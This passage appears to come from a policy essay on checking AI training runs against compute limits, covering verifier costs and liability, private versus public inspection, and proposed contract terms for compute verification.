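With ten clients, the verifier would charge a developer about $5.7 million a year to check a 10^26 run: $1.5 million for fixed costs and $4.2 million for re-running. Wrongly halting the example cluster for one day would cost more than that, $7.2 million. If each client had a 5% chance of one such mistake a year, the expected losses across all ten would be $3.6 million a year, almost a quarter of the verifier's fixed costs. A verifier liable for these losses in full would have to charge much more or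 buy insurance, and an insurer would have no past claims from which to set a premium.

The damage from a missed breach is harder to price. The developer would owe any fine, but under a treaty the main harm would be the existence of a forbidden model, which no firm could compensate for. A contract that made the verifier pay only for wrongful stops would encourage it to let doubtful runs continue, while one that made it pay only for missed breaches would lead it to stop too many runs.

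It would be better to judge the verifier by its method. If it followed the agreed procedure and kept within the agreed error margin, it should owe little or nothing for wrongly stopping a training run or wrongly letting one continue. A fund paid for by all developers could compensate any developer it wrongly stopped. A verifier that skipped checks, leaked secrets or falsified a result should face full liability and lose its accreditation. This would work only if someone regularly repeated some of the verifier's checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

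### A private service or a public inspectorate

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel isn't perfect. One large difference is that a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't choose the examiner or refuse the examination. American national banks pay for their federal supervision through compulsory fees, so the industry funds the examiners without hiring them.

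A public inspectorate's clearest advantage over a private verifier would be in looking for undeclared runs, because it could demand records from every cloud provider and electricity company. A private verifier sees only what its client shows it and what others volunteer. The inspectorate could also compel disclosure and punish leaks. It would not need ten clients to survive, and if the legal metric changed, it would have to retrain its staff but would not go out of business.

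A government agency that did this work would have to recruit engineers whom AI companies pay very well. A government might also use the agency to harass a company it disliked or protect one it favoured, and developers would worry about giving trade secrets to an agency that shared them with the military. The United States shows little sign of creating such an agency, since the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat. The EU is better placed because its AI Office already has powers to investigate and gets technical help from METR.

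It would be sensible to divide the work between accredited private verifiers and a small public body. The verifiers would check declared runs, a task that needs specialised engineers but few legal powers. The public body would assign the verifiers, collect a levy from developers to pay them, repeat a sample of their checks and look for undeclared runs. Under a treaty, this arrangement would not satisfy a rival state, because that state would want its own inspectors or a joint body.

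### Terms of a workable contract

METR has proposed some minimum conditions for embedded work, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For a compute check under a national regulator, the terms could be:

| Subject | Term |
| --- | --- |
| Appointment | The regulator assigns an accredited verifier for three years. The developer can object only to a specific conflict of interest. |
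| Fee | A levy on developers pays a published rate, whatever the result. |
| Independence | The verifier and its staff hold no shares in any AI developer and sell the client nothing else. |
| Counting rule | The contract names the exact version of the rule, the items to report and the largest acceptable error. |
| Declared runs | The verifier sees job logs and measured utilisation, gets billing records directly from the cloud provider, and chooses which parts of the run to repeat. |
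| Other runs | The developer lists all its clusters and cloud accounts and explains its remaining chip-hours. |
| Staff | Any employee can speak to the verifier without the company's knowledge. |
| Secrets | Weights, data and architecture stay on the developer's premises or in a supervised neutral cluster. |
| Publication | The verifier publishes whether the total is above the threshold, how large the error could be and what it could not check. |
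| Redaction | The developer can redact only categories agreed in advance. The regulator gets the full report. |
| Halt | Under a hard limit, the contract fixes the stopping point and names who carries out the stop and who reviews it. |
| Liability | A shared fund covers honest mistakes. The verifier pays for negligence, leaks and fraud. |

A developer would probably resist the terms on other runs and on staff most strongly, because they expose work unrelated to the declared model. Without those terms, the verifier could still certify the declared run, but it would have to state publicly that it had not looked for other runs.

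The contract also has to prevent the developer from dismissing the verifier when the compute count approaches the limit, so only the regulator should be able to end the contract early. If the verifier resigned or went bankrupt during a run, the regulator would assign a replacement. Until the replacement had taken its first readings, the count would rise as though every chip were running at peak speed.
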